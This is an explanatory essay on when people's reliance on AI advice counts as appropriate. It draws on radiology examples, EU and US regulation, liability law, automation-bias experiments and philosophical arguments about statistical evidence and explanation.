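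Patients and institutions have different things to lose, so they may weigh the same errors differently. Suppose a hospital with few scanner appointments treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a needless recall, while its patients treat it as 100 times as bad. A clinician who recalls the flagged patients is then under-relying on the AI by the hospital's weighting, but relying on it appropriately by the patients' weighting. Under the policy standard, the hospital and its patients can reach these opposite verdicts even if they agree on every probability. A hospital can also weigh misses more heavily than its patients do. If it fears being sued for a miss, it may recall people who would rather take the risk.

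When a decision mostly affects one patient, the clinician can ask what the patient prefers. A flagged patient with a 6% chance of illness could reasonably decline an invasive test that another patient would insist on. Recalls are harder to leave to individual choice because they take appointments from other people, so a screening programme needs a common threshold. Staff need to know that threshold, because someone told only to catch the AI's mistakes can't work out whether a 6% risk is high enough to act on.

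## Why do laws and professions ask for judgement in each case?

A hospital can compare policies by their total results over a thousand patients, but each patient has only one scan, and legal rights mostly belong to individuals. Several rules on AI advice therefore concern what a person does, or could do, in a particular case. None of the four rules below requires the person's decision to be correct.

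| Rule | What it covers | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The power to override any output |
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Automated decisions that seriously affect someone | Real human involvement, or a legal exception with safeguards |
| US test for clinical decision support | Software that advises clinicians without counting as a medical device | The means to review each recommendation |
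| US Medicare Advantage rules | Insurers' decisions about whether to pay for care | Real review of the patient's own circumstances |

### The power to override

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit or sort job applications. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in 2026, requires the people overseeing such a system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation".

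Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a system but doesn't require them to use it well. A system with clear instructions and an easy way to override it could meet the article's conditions even if its users accepted every error. The article also doesn't set a level of reliance, so a radiologist who understood the AI's record and followed it in all 270 disagreements would not obviously be doing anything wrong. It warns only about relying too much, although the clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' pooled studies more often relied too little.

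When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces the share of false matches accepted from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of true matches rejected from 10% to 19%. The legislators have in effect decided that acting on a false match is worse than rejecting a true one.

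None of this applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

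The power to override an AI may do little if nobody has the time or confidence to use it. US states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for government AI that include human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that such review can become "procedural theater". Spatola's own research found that people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, and were then worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use of a system, which would bring the rules closer to requiring real review as well as the power to override.

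### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

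*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule by having an employee make the final choice. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

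The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a lender relies this heavily on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there could be a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

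According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), this factual finding about the banks' behaviour made the score a decision. But a high refusal rate doesn't show that nobody reviewed the applications. If the scores were good, a loan officer who studied every file carefully might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Similarly, in the 1,000 cases, the radiologist and the AI agree 730 times before the radiologist has seen the AI's answer. To tell agreement from reliance, a court would need to know what the officer thought before seeing the score, and banks seldom record that.

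The ruling also creates a difficulty for the policy standard. Under that standard, loan officers should follow a score every time if it predicts repayment better than they do in every kind of case they can distinguish. Doing so is very close to the pattern that made SCHUFA's score a decision. A lender can still follow such a policy, but it needs one of the exceptions and the safeguards that come with it. Having an employee approve whatever the score suggests doesn't remove that need, because under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

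Overall accuracy matters in this law too. The CJEU said that a national law authorising automated decisions must require sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors. But OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her was incorrect, and her complaint shows why an applicant might want more than an accurate system. Suppose an agency's scores are right 95% of the time, but one applicant's score includes somebody else's unpaid debt. The agency's overall accuracy doesn't correct that score, and the applicant may be the only person able to spot the mistake. A right to contest the decision lets the applicant supply information that neither the system nor the lender has.

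Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it, but member states' first compromise draft dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on the wider package of changes. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate the package with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

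### Can a doctor check the advice?

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its latest guidance on the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when they diagnose or treat an individual patient.

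This test concerns the software's purpose and what its developer discloses, so a developer can pass it even if busy doctors never read the explanation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA's 2022 guidance seemed to set disclosure requirements that were "virtually impossible to meet". Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the 2026 version more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation.

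Software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, says the FDA is concerned that automation bias leads clinicians to rely too much on recommendations, especially when time is short. Software that analyses medical images also counts as a device, so the radiologist's AI needs the FDA's permission no matter how well it explains its output.

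The FDA can demand evidence that software works if it counts as a device. Under the exemption, a doctor's ability to check each recommendation therefore replaces evidence about overall results. This is sensible if doctors really can check, but Fok and Weld's findings give reason to doubt that they can. Most of the explanations they reviewed described how an AI had reached its answer without letting people verify it. A regulator may accept a list of the factors behind a risk score even if a doctor can't tell from the list whether the score is right.

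American rules on health insurance require more. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. A 2023 rule requires these plans to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. The agency that runs Medicare explained in 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help, but an algorithm that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of those individual facts doesn't comply. For instance, a plan can't stop paying for a nursing home merely because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave by now. A California law in force since 2025 sets similar requirements for health insurers and allows only licensed professionals to decide whether care is medically necessary.

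The reasoning resembles Meehl's example of the broken leg. Suppose patients with a certain hip fracture usually go home after 17 days, but one patient falls again on day 15. A prediction made on admission could not have accounted for the second fall, but the clinical notes record it. These rules don't guarantee the right answer, because an insurer can consider every relevant record and still wrongly refuse to pay, and the patient then has to appeal.

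### Where overall results decide

Regulators often judge an AI by its overall results before anyone uses it on patients. In a *reader study*, clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the AI's help, and researchers compare how well they do. In 2018, the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a system for finding wrist fractures, partly because 24 clinicians who reviewed 200 cases detected fractures better with it. The developer didn't have to show that any of the clinicians had followed the system only when it was right.

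Screening programmes can go further and test a whole way of working on real patients. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

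The main measure in the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, so they include those the screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
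| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that the AI-supported programme was not worse on interval cancers by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. Its 12% lower rate of interval cancers could be due to chance, but the larger share of cancers found at screening probably wasn't. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. These results are strong evidence for the programme as a whole, and they support giving most mammograms less human review than before.

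About 82 women in the AI group still developed an interval cancer. If one of them sued, a court would want to know what was visible on her mammogram and what a competent radiologist would have done about it. The trial's averages would not settle her claim. A clinic can therefore adopt a system because of its overall results, while the radiologist still has to defend each decision separately.

The FDA may extend the use of tests of overall performance. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency has asked for views on a "competency-based approach" to medical devices that use generative AI. If that means testing a system's skills before it is used, as medical boards examine doctors, the approach would judge performance across many cases.

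### How courts judge a doctor who followed the AI

To win a negligence case, a patient normally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. A doctor isn't negligent merely because they followed an AI that turned out to be wrong or overrode one that turned out to be right. In a 1947 judgment about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand treated a person as negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

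So far this is much like the policy standard, but courts usually compare what a doctor did with accepted medical practice, which isn't always the policy with the best expected result. In 2019, Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this could mean for doctors who receive AI advice. The table shows the four ways they thought a patient could be harmed.

| The AI recommended | The doctor | Reason for the harm | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
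|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Followed it | Standard care was wrong for this patient | No |
| Standard care | Rejected it | Standard care was right | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Followed it | The advice was wrong | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Rejected it | The advice was right | No |

A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability whatever the AI recommends. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, so patients miss out on good advice that departs from standard practice. The public may be more forgiving than this analysis suggests, since participants in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment didn't judge doctors more harshly for accepting non-standard advice. The law may change if consulting an AI becomes part of standard care.

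Negligence cases also reach court only after someone has been harmed, when outcome bias is likely to affect how people see the decision. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed a brain bleed when the AI had found it. In a second invented case, about missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, 65% when there was no AI and 64% when the AI had missed it too. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly reduce support for the patient in either case compared with no AI, so the AI's disagreement hurt the defence more than its agreement helped.

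A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept every positive finding. Suppose the AI reports bleeds on 100 scans that the radiologist thinks are clear, and it is right about 5 of them. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 findings, 5 patients may be able to tell a jury that the AI was right. If the radiologist accepts them all, 95 people have unnecessary follow-up, and few of them are likely to sue. Accepting them all could well be the best policy if a missed bleed is bad enough, but the radiologist has the same legal incentive to do so even if it isn't.

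Jurors can consider an AI's general record if someone tells them about it, as some jurors did in the brain-bleed case. A hospital's records of past disagreements can therefore help the defence as well as the radiologist deciding what to do. The records could also help a patient whose radiologist followed the AI on a blurred scan, if they showed that the AI was usually wrong about such scans.

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in 2025 that doctors face an almost superhuman task. Hospitals expect them to reduce errors by using AI, but doctors must also decide when to follow it and when to override it, and they are responsible for both kinds of mistake. The researchers want hospitals to help with checklists, guidelines and practice in simulated cases. The task is superhuman only under the per-decision standard, since negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect judgement about when to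 trust AI. But doctors who have read about the mock juries may still worry.

### How scrutiny changes behaviour

People may rely less on AI just because someone is watching. *Barriers to AI Adoption* tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers to categorise images with an AI's recommendations. Each earned $10, and the best-rated 30% would get a second job at double the pay. The human resources specialist who rated them saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

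Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they didn't get better at choosing when to switch. Per 100 images, they switched about four fewer times and got nearly three more images wrong, so most of the extra advice they turned down would have helped.

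A similar drop would lead to more errors in the 1,000 cases. Suppose the radiologist switches to the AI's answer in 200 disagreements, correctly in 160 of them, and then learns that a supervisor will see every switch. If the radiologist then makes the same 14% fewer switches but chooses them equally well, that is 28 fewer switches, and correct decisions fall from 870 to about 853.

The workers seem to have feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. After the task, they could choose whether the employer's public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more than average. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong track records didn't restore their use of the AI.

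Their fear had some basis. The researcher later hired some of these workers to rate others, and they marked people down for using the AI, even though the raters' pay depended only on how accurate their partner would be. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, but in the original task three switches added roughly two correct answers. If the specialists judged as these workers did, people who switched less to hide their reliance still lowered their own ratings.

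Professionals may feel the same pressure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites a study in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI, and another in which judges changed how they used an algorithm's recommendations when public scrutiny increased. The second study can't isolate the effect of being seen, because scrutiny of judges rises as re-election approaches. The freelancers were sorting images for a small fee, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital.

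Legal liability adds a financial incentive, and it doesn't have to favour caution in every case. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) model a manufacturer that chooses an AI's accuracy and price. A user then decides whether to buy the AI and how much effort to put into judging what is at stake in each possible situation, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment. A wrong decision can harm a third party.

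If users know how accurate an AI is, the best rule is to make them pay for all the harm. They will then take the right amount of care and be willing to pay less to buy an inaccurate AI, which gives the manufacturer a reason to improve it. Charging users for individual outcomes can therefore lead them to the best overall policy, even though some will pay for errors they could not have foreseen. This works only if they are charged for all harm, because a hospital that had to pay when staff followed wrong advice, but not when they rejected right advice, would have a reason to make them override the AI too often.

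The conclusion changes if users overestimate the AI. Suppose an error would cause 1,000 units of harm and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but the user thinks it is wrong only 2% of the time. A user who is fully liable expects to pay 20 per case when the true average is 100, so they will take too little care and overpay for the AI by up to 80. If the manufacturer has to cover half of the harm, the user underestimates their own average payment by only 40, and the manufacturer pays 50 per case on average, which it can reduce by making the AI more accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability can improve both the AI's accuracy and the user's effort, though not under all conditions.

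EU law has moved some way towards sharing liability. A revised directive from 2024, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that manufacturers' liability for defective products covers software. But the Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

In the model, any rule that demands real review is also hard to enforce, because nobody else can observe how hard the user thinks. A court therefore can't punish someone for thinking too little. A hospital's software can record that a radiologist opened a scan, looked at it for 40 seconds and clicked "agree", but not whether the radiologist would have noticed a bleed.

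## Can someone answer for a good policy that fails in one case?

The stroke patient whose bleed the radiologist missed might ask why the scan was signed off as clear. The hospital could reply that when its radiologists and its AI system disagree, the AI is right 78% of the time. That may be an excellent reason for a rule of following the AI, but the hospital could give the same reply to every patient. This patient wants to know what the mark on their scan looked like, why the radiologist disregarded it, and whether anyone looked again.

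One moral argument for judging case by case starts from that wish. Whoever makes a decision that seriously affects someone owes that person reasons about their own case, and a success rate isn't one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on similar grounds, arguing that people need explanations to present their interests, find their way through a system of rules and hold someone to account for mistakes. A patient who is told that the mark looked like a normal blood vessel can ask another doctor whether that is plausible, which they couldn't do if they were told only "78%".

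### Is a success rate evidence about one person?

Philosophers of law have a similar argument about statistics in court. In a 1986 article, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a taxi that forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab operates six of the town's ten taxis, so the taxi was probably one of theirs, but it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay on that evidence alone. Thomson thought this was because a court needs individualised evidence, which is causally connected in the right way to the fact it is supposed to prove. If a witness reports a red taxi, the taxi's colour helped cause the report, but it had no effect on how many of the town's taxis belong to Red Cab.

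*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar case about a bus. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the first kind of evidence but usually reject the second.

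Suppose there are 100 such accidents, 70 caused by Blue Bus and 30 by its only rival. The table compares a court that always decides by market share with one that always believes the witness.

| | Market share | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bus pays for its own accidents | 70 | 49 |
| Blue Bus pays for the rival's accidents | 30 | 9 |
| The rival pays for its own accidents | 0 | 21 |
| The rival pays for Blue Bus's accidents | 0 | 21 |
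| Wrong verdicts | 30 | 30 |

Both courts are right 70% of the time, but they differ in what Enoch and colleagues call *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to the rival, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

It isn't obvious why a court should care about this if it makes the same number of mistakes either way. Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitivity because of incentives, not for its own sake. Under the market-share rule, the rival never pays, however badly its drivers behave. Enoch and Spectre repeat their general doubt that theories of knowledge should determine legal policy in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), part of a later exchange with Michael Pardo, who thinks a different property of beliefs matters in law. So their work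 explains why a success rate feels like the wrong kind of reason, but it doesn't show that decision-makers owe people a different kind.

It also doesn't count against AI advice in general. An AI that examines a patient's scan is more like the witness, because its answer depends on what is in the scan. A credit score based only on an applicant's postcode is more like the market share, since the applicant would get the same score however carefully they handled money.

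But an AI can be like the witness on most scans and like the market share on some. Suppose it clears every scan where the only sign of trouble is a faint mark, and 10% of such marks are bleeds. It is then right for 90% of these patients, but any of them could fairly complain that it would have cleared them whether or not they had a bleed. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and the radiologist can't tell the marks apart either, following the AI is still the best policy. But the complaint gives the hospital a reason to find out how often the AI detects bleeds of this kind, which its overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

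### The people whom individual judgement harms

Relying on individual judgement also harms patients. If the radiologist in the 1,000 cases always follows the AI, 60 patients get a wrong reading when the radiologist's first answer was right. Each of them can say that a doctor read their scan correctly and then deferred to a machine. But if the radiologist keeps every first answer, 210 patients can say that the hospital had the right answer on its screen and ignored it. These patients are as real as the 60, and the hospital could identify them from its records.

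Before the scans, nobody knows who will be in which group. Each patient has a 90% chance of a correct reading if the radiologist follows the AI and a 75% chance if not, so each has a reason to prefer the policy of following it. This reason concerns the individual patient because it is about their own chances.

The hospital's appeal to 90% fails for patients it can already recognise as exceptions. In disagreements over blurred scans, the AI was right in only 12 of 50 cases. A patient with a blurred scan can reject the appeal because the hospital knows, or could know, that the figure is misleading for them. To justify its policy to that patient, the hospital has to take the blur into account. It can't account for differences that nobody could detect, and it seems unreasonable to demand that it do so.

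People may want a chance to be heard even if it doesn't improve the decision. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie argue that defendants should be able to present evidence on their own behalf even when the court doesn't need it to reach the right result. A hospital can offer something like this without giving up its policy, for instance by explaining the rule and letting patients request a second reading. The moral argument is a much more persuasive case for doing that than for letting radiologists override the AI when this leads to more errors.

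### Are better results enough?

Philosophers have had much the same dispute over AI systems whose outputs nobody can explain. Buijsman (2026) reviews the dispute in *Accuracy is not all you need!* and takes a position between the two sides.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should not put explainability ahead of accuracy in areas where they don't understand the underlying causes. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could harm patients by leaving diseases undiagnosed or exposing people to unnecessary tests. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma concluded in 2021 that people are justified in believing an AI's results if a reliable process produces them, even if nobody can see how that process works. Their standard for reliability requires more than accuracy. A system that claimed to detect criminals from photographs of faces might score well on a test, but it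 would fail their standard because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality.

Buijsman connects this side with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, and a verdict is justified if the court consistently followed it. The comparison favours judging policies, but someone still has to check what happened in the particular case, because even a good trial procedure doesn't justify a verdict if the judge skipped half of it.

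On the other side, Vredenburgh and others argue that people need explanations even if those explanations wouldn't change the outcomes. Bram Vaassen says that people can't shape their lives according to their own goals if they don't understand the decisions that affect them. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe explanations as a condition of democratic legitimacy.

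Buijsman thinks that even people who care only about outcomes should usually want explanations, because an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one cited experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an AI that was right 85% of the time did worse than those given one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they put in less effort. Explanations can also help people contest mistakes and help developers correct them.

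Another of Buijsman's examples is weaker than it appears. Buijsman presents Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews as a case in which people failed to benefit from an AI with 86% accuracy. But the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, so participants would have gained nothing by always following it. Buijsman also acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions, and argues that this is because they don't make AI systems understandable. If so, the argument supports explanations that developers mostly can't provide yet.

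Buijsman concludes that a lack of explanations is a strong reason to look for another way of using an AI system, but not an immediate reason to reject it. If the system does lead to better results despite the problems above, there is no outcome-based argument against it. People must be able to explain the final decision, rather than the AI's output. Buijsman would therefore avoid systems whose output is the final decision or close to it, because they leave people merely checking the AI.

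One alternative is an AI that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests to doctors who suspect sepsis, but doesn't predict whether the patient has it. The doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis. Another is a health insurer's system that automatically pays claims with a high enough score and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the AI's advice. The employee who refuses a claim can give the claimant reasons.

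The insurer's arrangement works because a wrong "yes" costs the company money and doesn't hurt the person who made the claim. In the stroke case, a wrong "no bleed" could kill the patient, and if the hospital automated the easy cases, no person could give reasons for the decision to the patients whose bleeds the AI missed. An AI that recommended a second scan when a mark was hard to interpret would suit the radiologist better. Under Buijsman's proposal, a hospital should avoid the original system, which gives its own verdict on the scan, if it can find a better arrangement.

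### What a good record justifies

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply Durán's approach to the person and the AI together. They argue that someone outside the process, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting its result if and only if a reliable process of interaction between human and AI produced it.

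Complementary performance, in which the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, is what Ferrario and colleagues call "evidential rather than constitutive". It is evidence that a process is reliable, but it doesn't make the process reliable. A process can be reliable without it, since always following a perfect AI would be perfectly reliable even though nobody can outperform that AI. It also doesn't guarantee reliability, because a person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 55% of the time might reach 58% together, which is still poor. Good overall results can also hide bad ones for a particular group of patients.

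They therefore also want other evidence, such as whether the task makes medical sense, whether staff know the system's weaknesses, and whether anyone monitors it after updates. They advise regulators not to require complementary performance, because organisations would pursue that narrow target and neglect the rest.

They also count what the improvement costs:

Net gain = errors avoided compared with the better of the two alone − λ × cost

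Here λ is the minimum number of errors the team must avoid per unit of resources used, such as a minute of a doctor's time, for an institution to consider the improvement worthwhile. In the 1,000 cases, a radiologist who follows the AI on sharp scans and overrides it on blurred ones makes 74 errors, 26 fewer than the AI alone. The radiologist has to read all 1,000 scans first to find the disagreements. At three minutes per scan, that takes 50 hours, or nearly two hours for each error avoided. Most hospitals would probably spend that long to avoid a missed bleed, but it would probably be too long to avoid an error in sorting holiday photographs.

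Ferrario and colleagues' conclusion is about when people are justified in believing a result, and they accept that a reliable process will sometimes produce wrong ones. A patient may therefore have been right to believe the all-clear and still want an account of it after learning about the bleed. The hospital's record can justify the patient's belief without providing that account.

### Who answers for what?

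The most reasonable way to meet the patient's demand is to divide the responsibility. The people who choose a policy can answer for its expected results, since they decide which AI to buy, how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, and how much time staff have for each scan. The person who uses the AI can answer for applying the policy properly and for noticing when a case falls outside it. The table applies this division to six ways the radiologist and the AI might miss a bleed.

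| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The hospital never checked how the AI performs on blurred scans | The hospital |
| The hospital told staff to override the AI on blurred scans, but the radiologist followed it | The radiologist |
| The radiologist knew that the patient had just fallen down the stairs but didn't consider it | The radiologist |
| The hospital allowed 20 seconds per scan | The hospital |
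| The developer changed the AI without telling the hospital | The developer |
| Everyone properly applied the best available rule, but it failed | The hospital, though nobody is to blame |

In the last row, the hospital did nothing wrong, but it can still answer for the error. It can tell the patient what the radiologist saw, why the rule was to follow the AI on scans like theirs, and how many patients would suffer under the alternative. It can also pay for the patient's care and check whether the case reveals a new kind of exception. A patient might reasonably expect all of this from an institution that benefits from the policy in most other cases.

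Organisations have an incentive to divide responsibility less fairly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls one possible result a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish warned that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

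Ben Green made a related argument about governments in 2022, after examining 41 policies that provide for human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shift responsibility for failures onto front-line staff. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

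The radiologist's 74 errors show how this could happen. The radiologist and the AI made the same mistake in 40 of them, and the best available rule gave the wrong answer in the other 34. The radiologist applied that rule every time and signed all 74 reports. If the hospital's contract makes whoever signs a report responsible for its accuracy, the hospital can blame the radiologist for errors that no rule it provided would have prevented.

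Green's remedy would rightly put the burden of proof on the institution. A hospital that wants to hold radiologists responsible for catching the AI's errors should first show that they can do so under ordinary working conditions, because their signatures alone don't show this.

### Grading the checks instead of the result

A third standard avoids some of these problems by judging how carefully a person checked the AI. Under this standard, reliance is appropriate if the person made the checks the situation required before accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

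The idea comes from research on people who monitor automatic machinery. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a fault doesn't prove an operator was complacent, though investigators often treat it that way. An operator with many instruments can't watch all of them at once, so even one who follows the best schedule for checking them will miss some faults. Suppose the best schedule allows one look at a gauge every ten minutes, and a fault becomes dangerous four minutes after it starts. An operator who follows the schedule perfectly will notice only about 40% of such faults in time. To prove complacency, an investigator has to show that the operator looked less often than they should have. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's point that poor system design may be the real cause.

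Bahner, Hüper and Manzey applied this idea in a 2008 experiment by comparing the information people looked at before accepting an automated diagnosis with the information they needed to verify it. A companion study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same approach. In it, 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with the help of an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Students could check each diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The researchers worked out in advance which readings students needed to verify each diagnosis, and scored them by the share of these they opened before ordering a repair.

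The aid correctly diagnosed the first nine faults, and students opened 60% of the necessary readings on average. The aid then missed two faults, and its diagnosis of the last one was wrong. Seventeen of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair. Over the first nine faults, those 17 had opened 49% of the necessary readings, compared with 89% for the six who caught the error.

This is the best evidence for the third standard. During the first nine faults, a student who accepted every diagnosis without checking would have scored perfectly under the per-decision standard, because every diagnosis was right. The record of checks revealed the weakness before it caused an error. A supervisor can also use such a record to judge a single case without waiting for the outcome, and a patient can learn from it what anyone did about their scan.

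The score was less useful for missed alarms. Students who noticed the first fault the aid missed had not checked significantly more beforehand than students who didn't, though with so few people a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Their training seems to have mattered more. Half the students had seen the aid miss faults during practice, while the others had only heard that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault after practice, 18% of those who had seen it miss faults failed to react in time, compared with 80% of the others. But seeing missed alarms in practice didn't make students check the diagnoses more thoroughly. An employer who never shows staff how a system's diagnoses fail therefore shares responsibility when staff don't check the diagnoses.

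A fair grade also depends on workload. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Casner and Schooler's (2015) study of airline pilots, *Vigilance impossible*, attributes missed events to diligence as well as distraction and daydreaming. A pilot busy with one duty can't monitor something else. If most competent people would skip a check under the same conditions, the schedule is probably more at fault than the person who skipped it.

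### When is a check worth making?

Checking everything would give the highest score, but it would often waste time. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who consults the AI's documentation, reads the latest research and interrupts colleagues for second opinions before deciding whether to rely on it. His colleagues follow and reject the AI's advice just as appropriately with far less effort. For Ferrario, good reliance has to be efficient as well as appropriate, and Bob's is inefficient.

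Suppose that in the 1,000 cases a second look takes five minutes, catches half of the errors, and never flags a correct reading as wrong. The AI is wrong in 60 of the 270 cases where it and the radiologist disagree, so checking all 270 would find 30 errors and take 45 minutes per error found. In the 730 cases where they agree, both are wrong in 40. Checking all of those would find 20 errors and take about three hours per error found. A hospital could sensibly require a second look when the radiologist and the AI disagree, but not when they agree.

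Deciding which checks a situation requires therefore takes the same calculation as the policy standard, with the radiologist's time counted among the downsides. The third standard is best understood as the policy standard applied to looking for information, plus a record of whether the person followed the policy.

A check is also useless if it can't reveal an error. Suppose the hospital requires radiologists to open a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI. When the AI overlooks a bleed, the heatmap may highlight the rest of the brain, much as it would for a healthy patient. A radiologist who opened it every time would follow the rule perfectly without catching any of these errors. As in the test Enoch and colleagues apply to evidence, a check should count only if its result would probably have been different had the AI been wrong.

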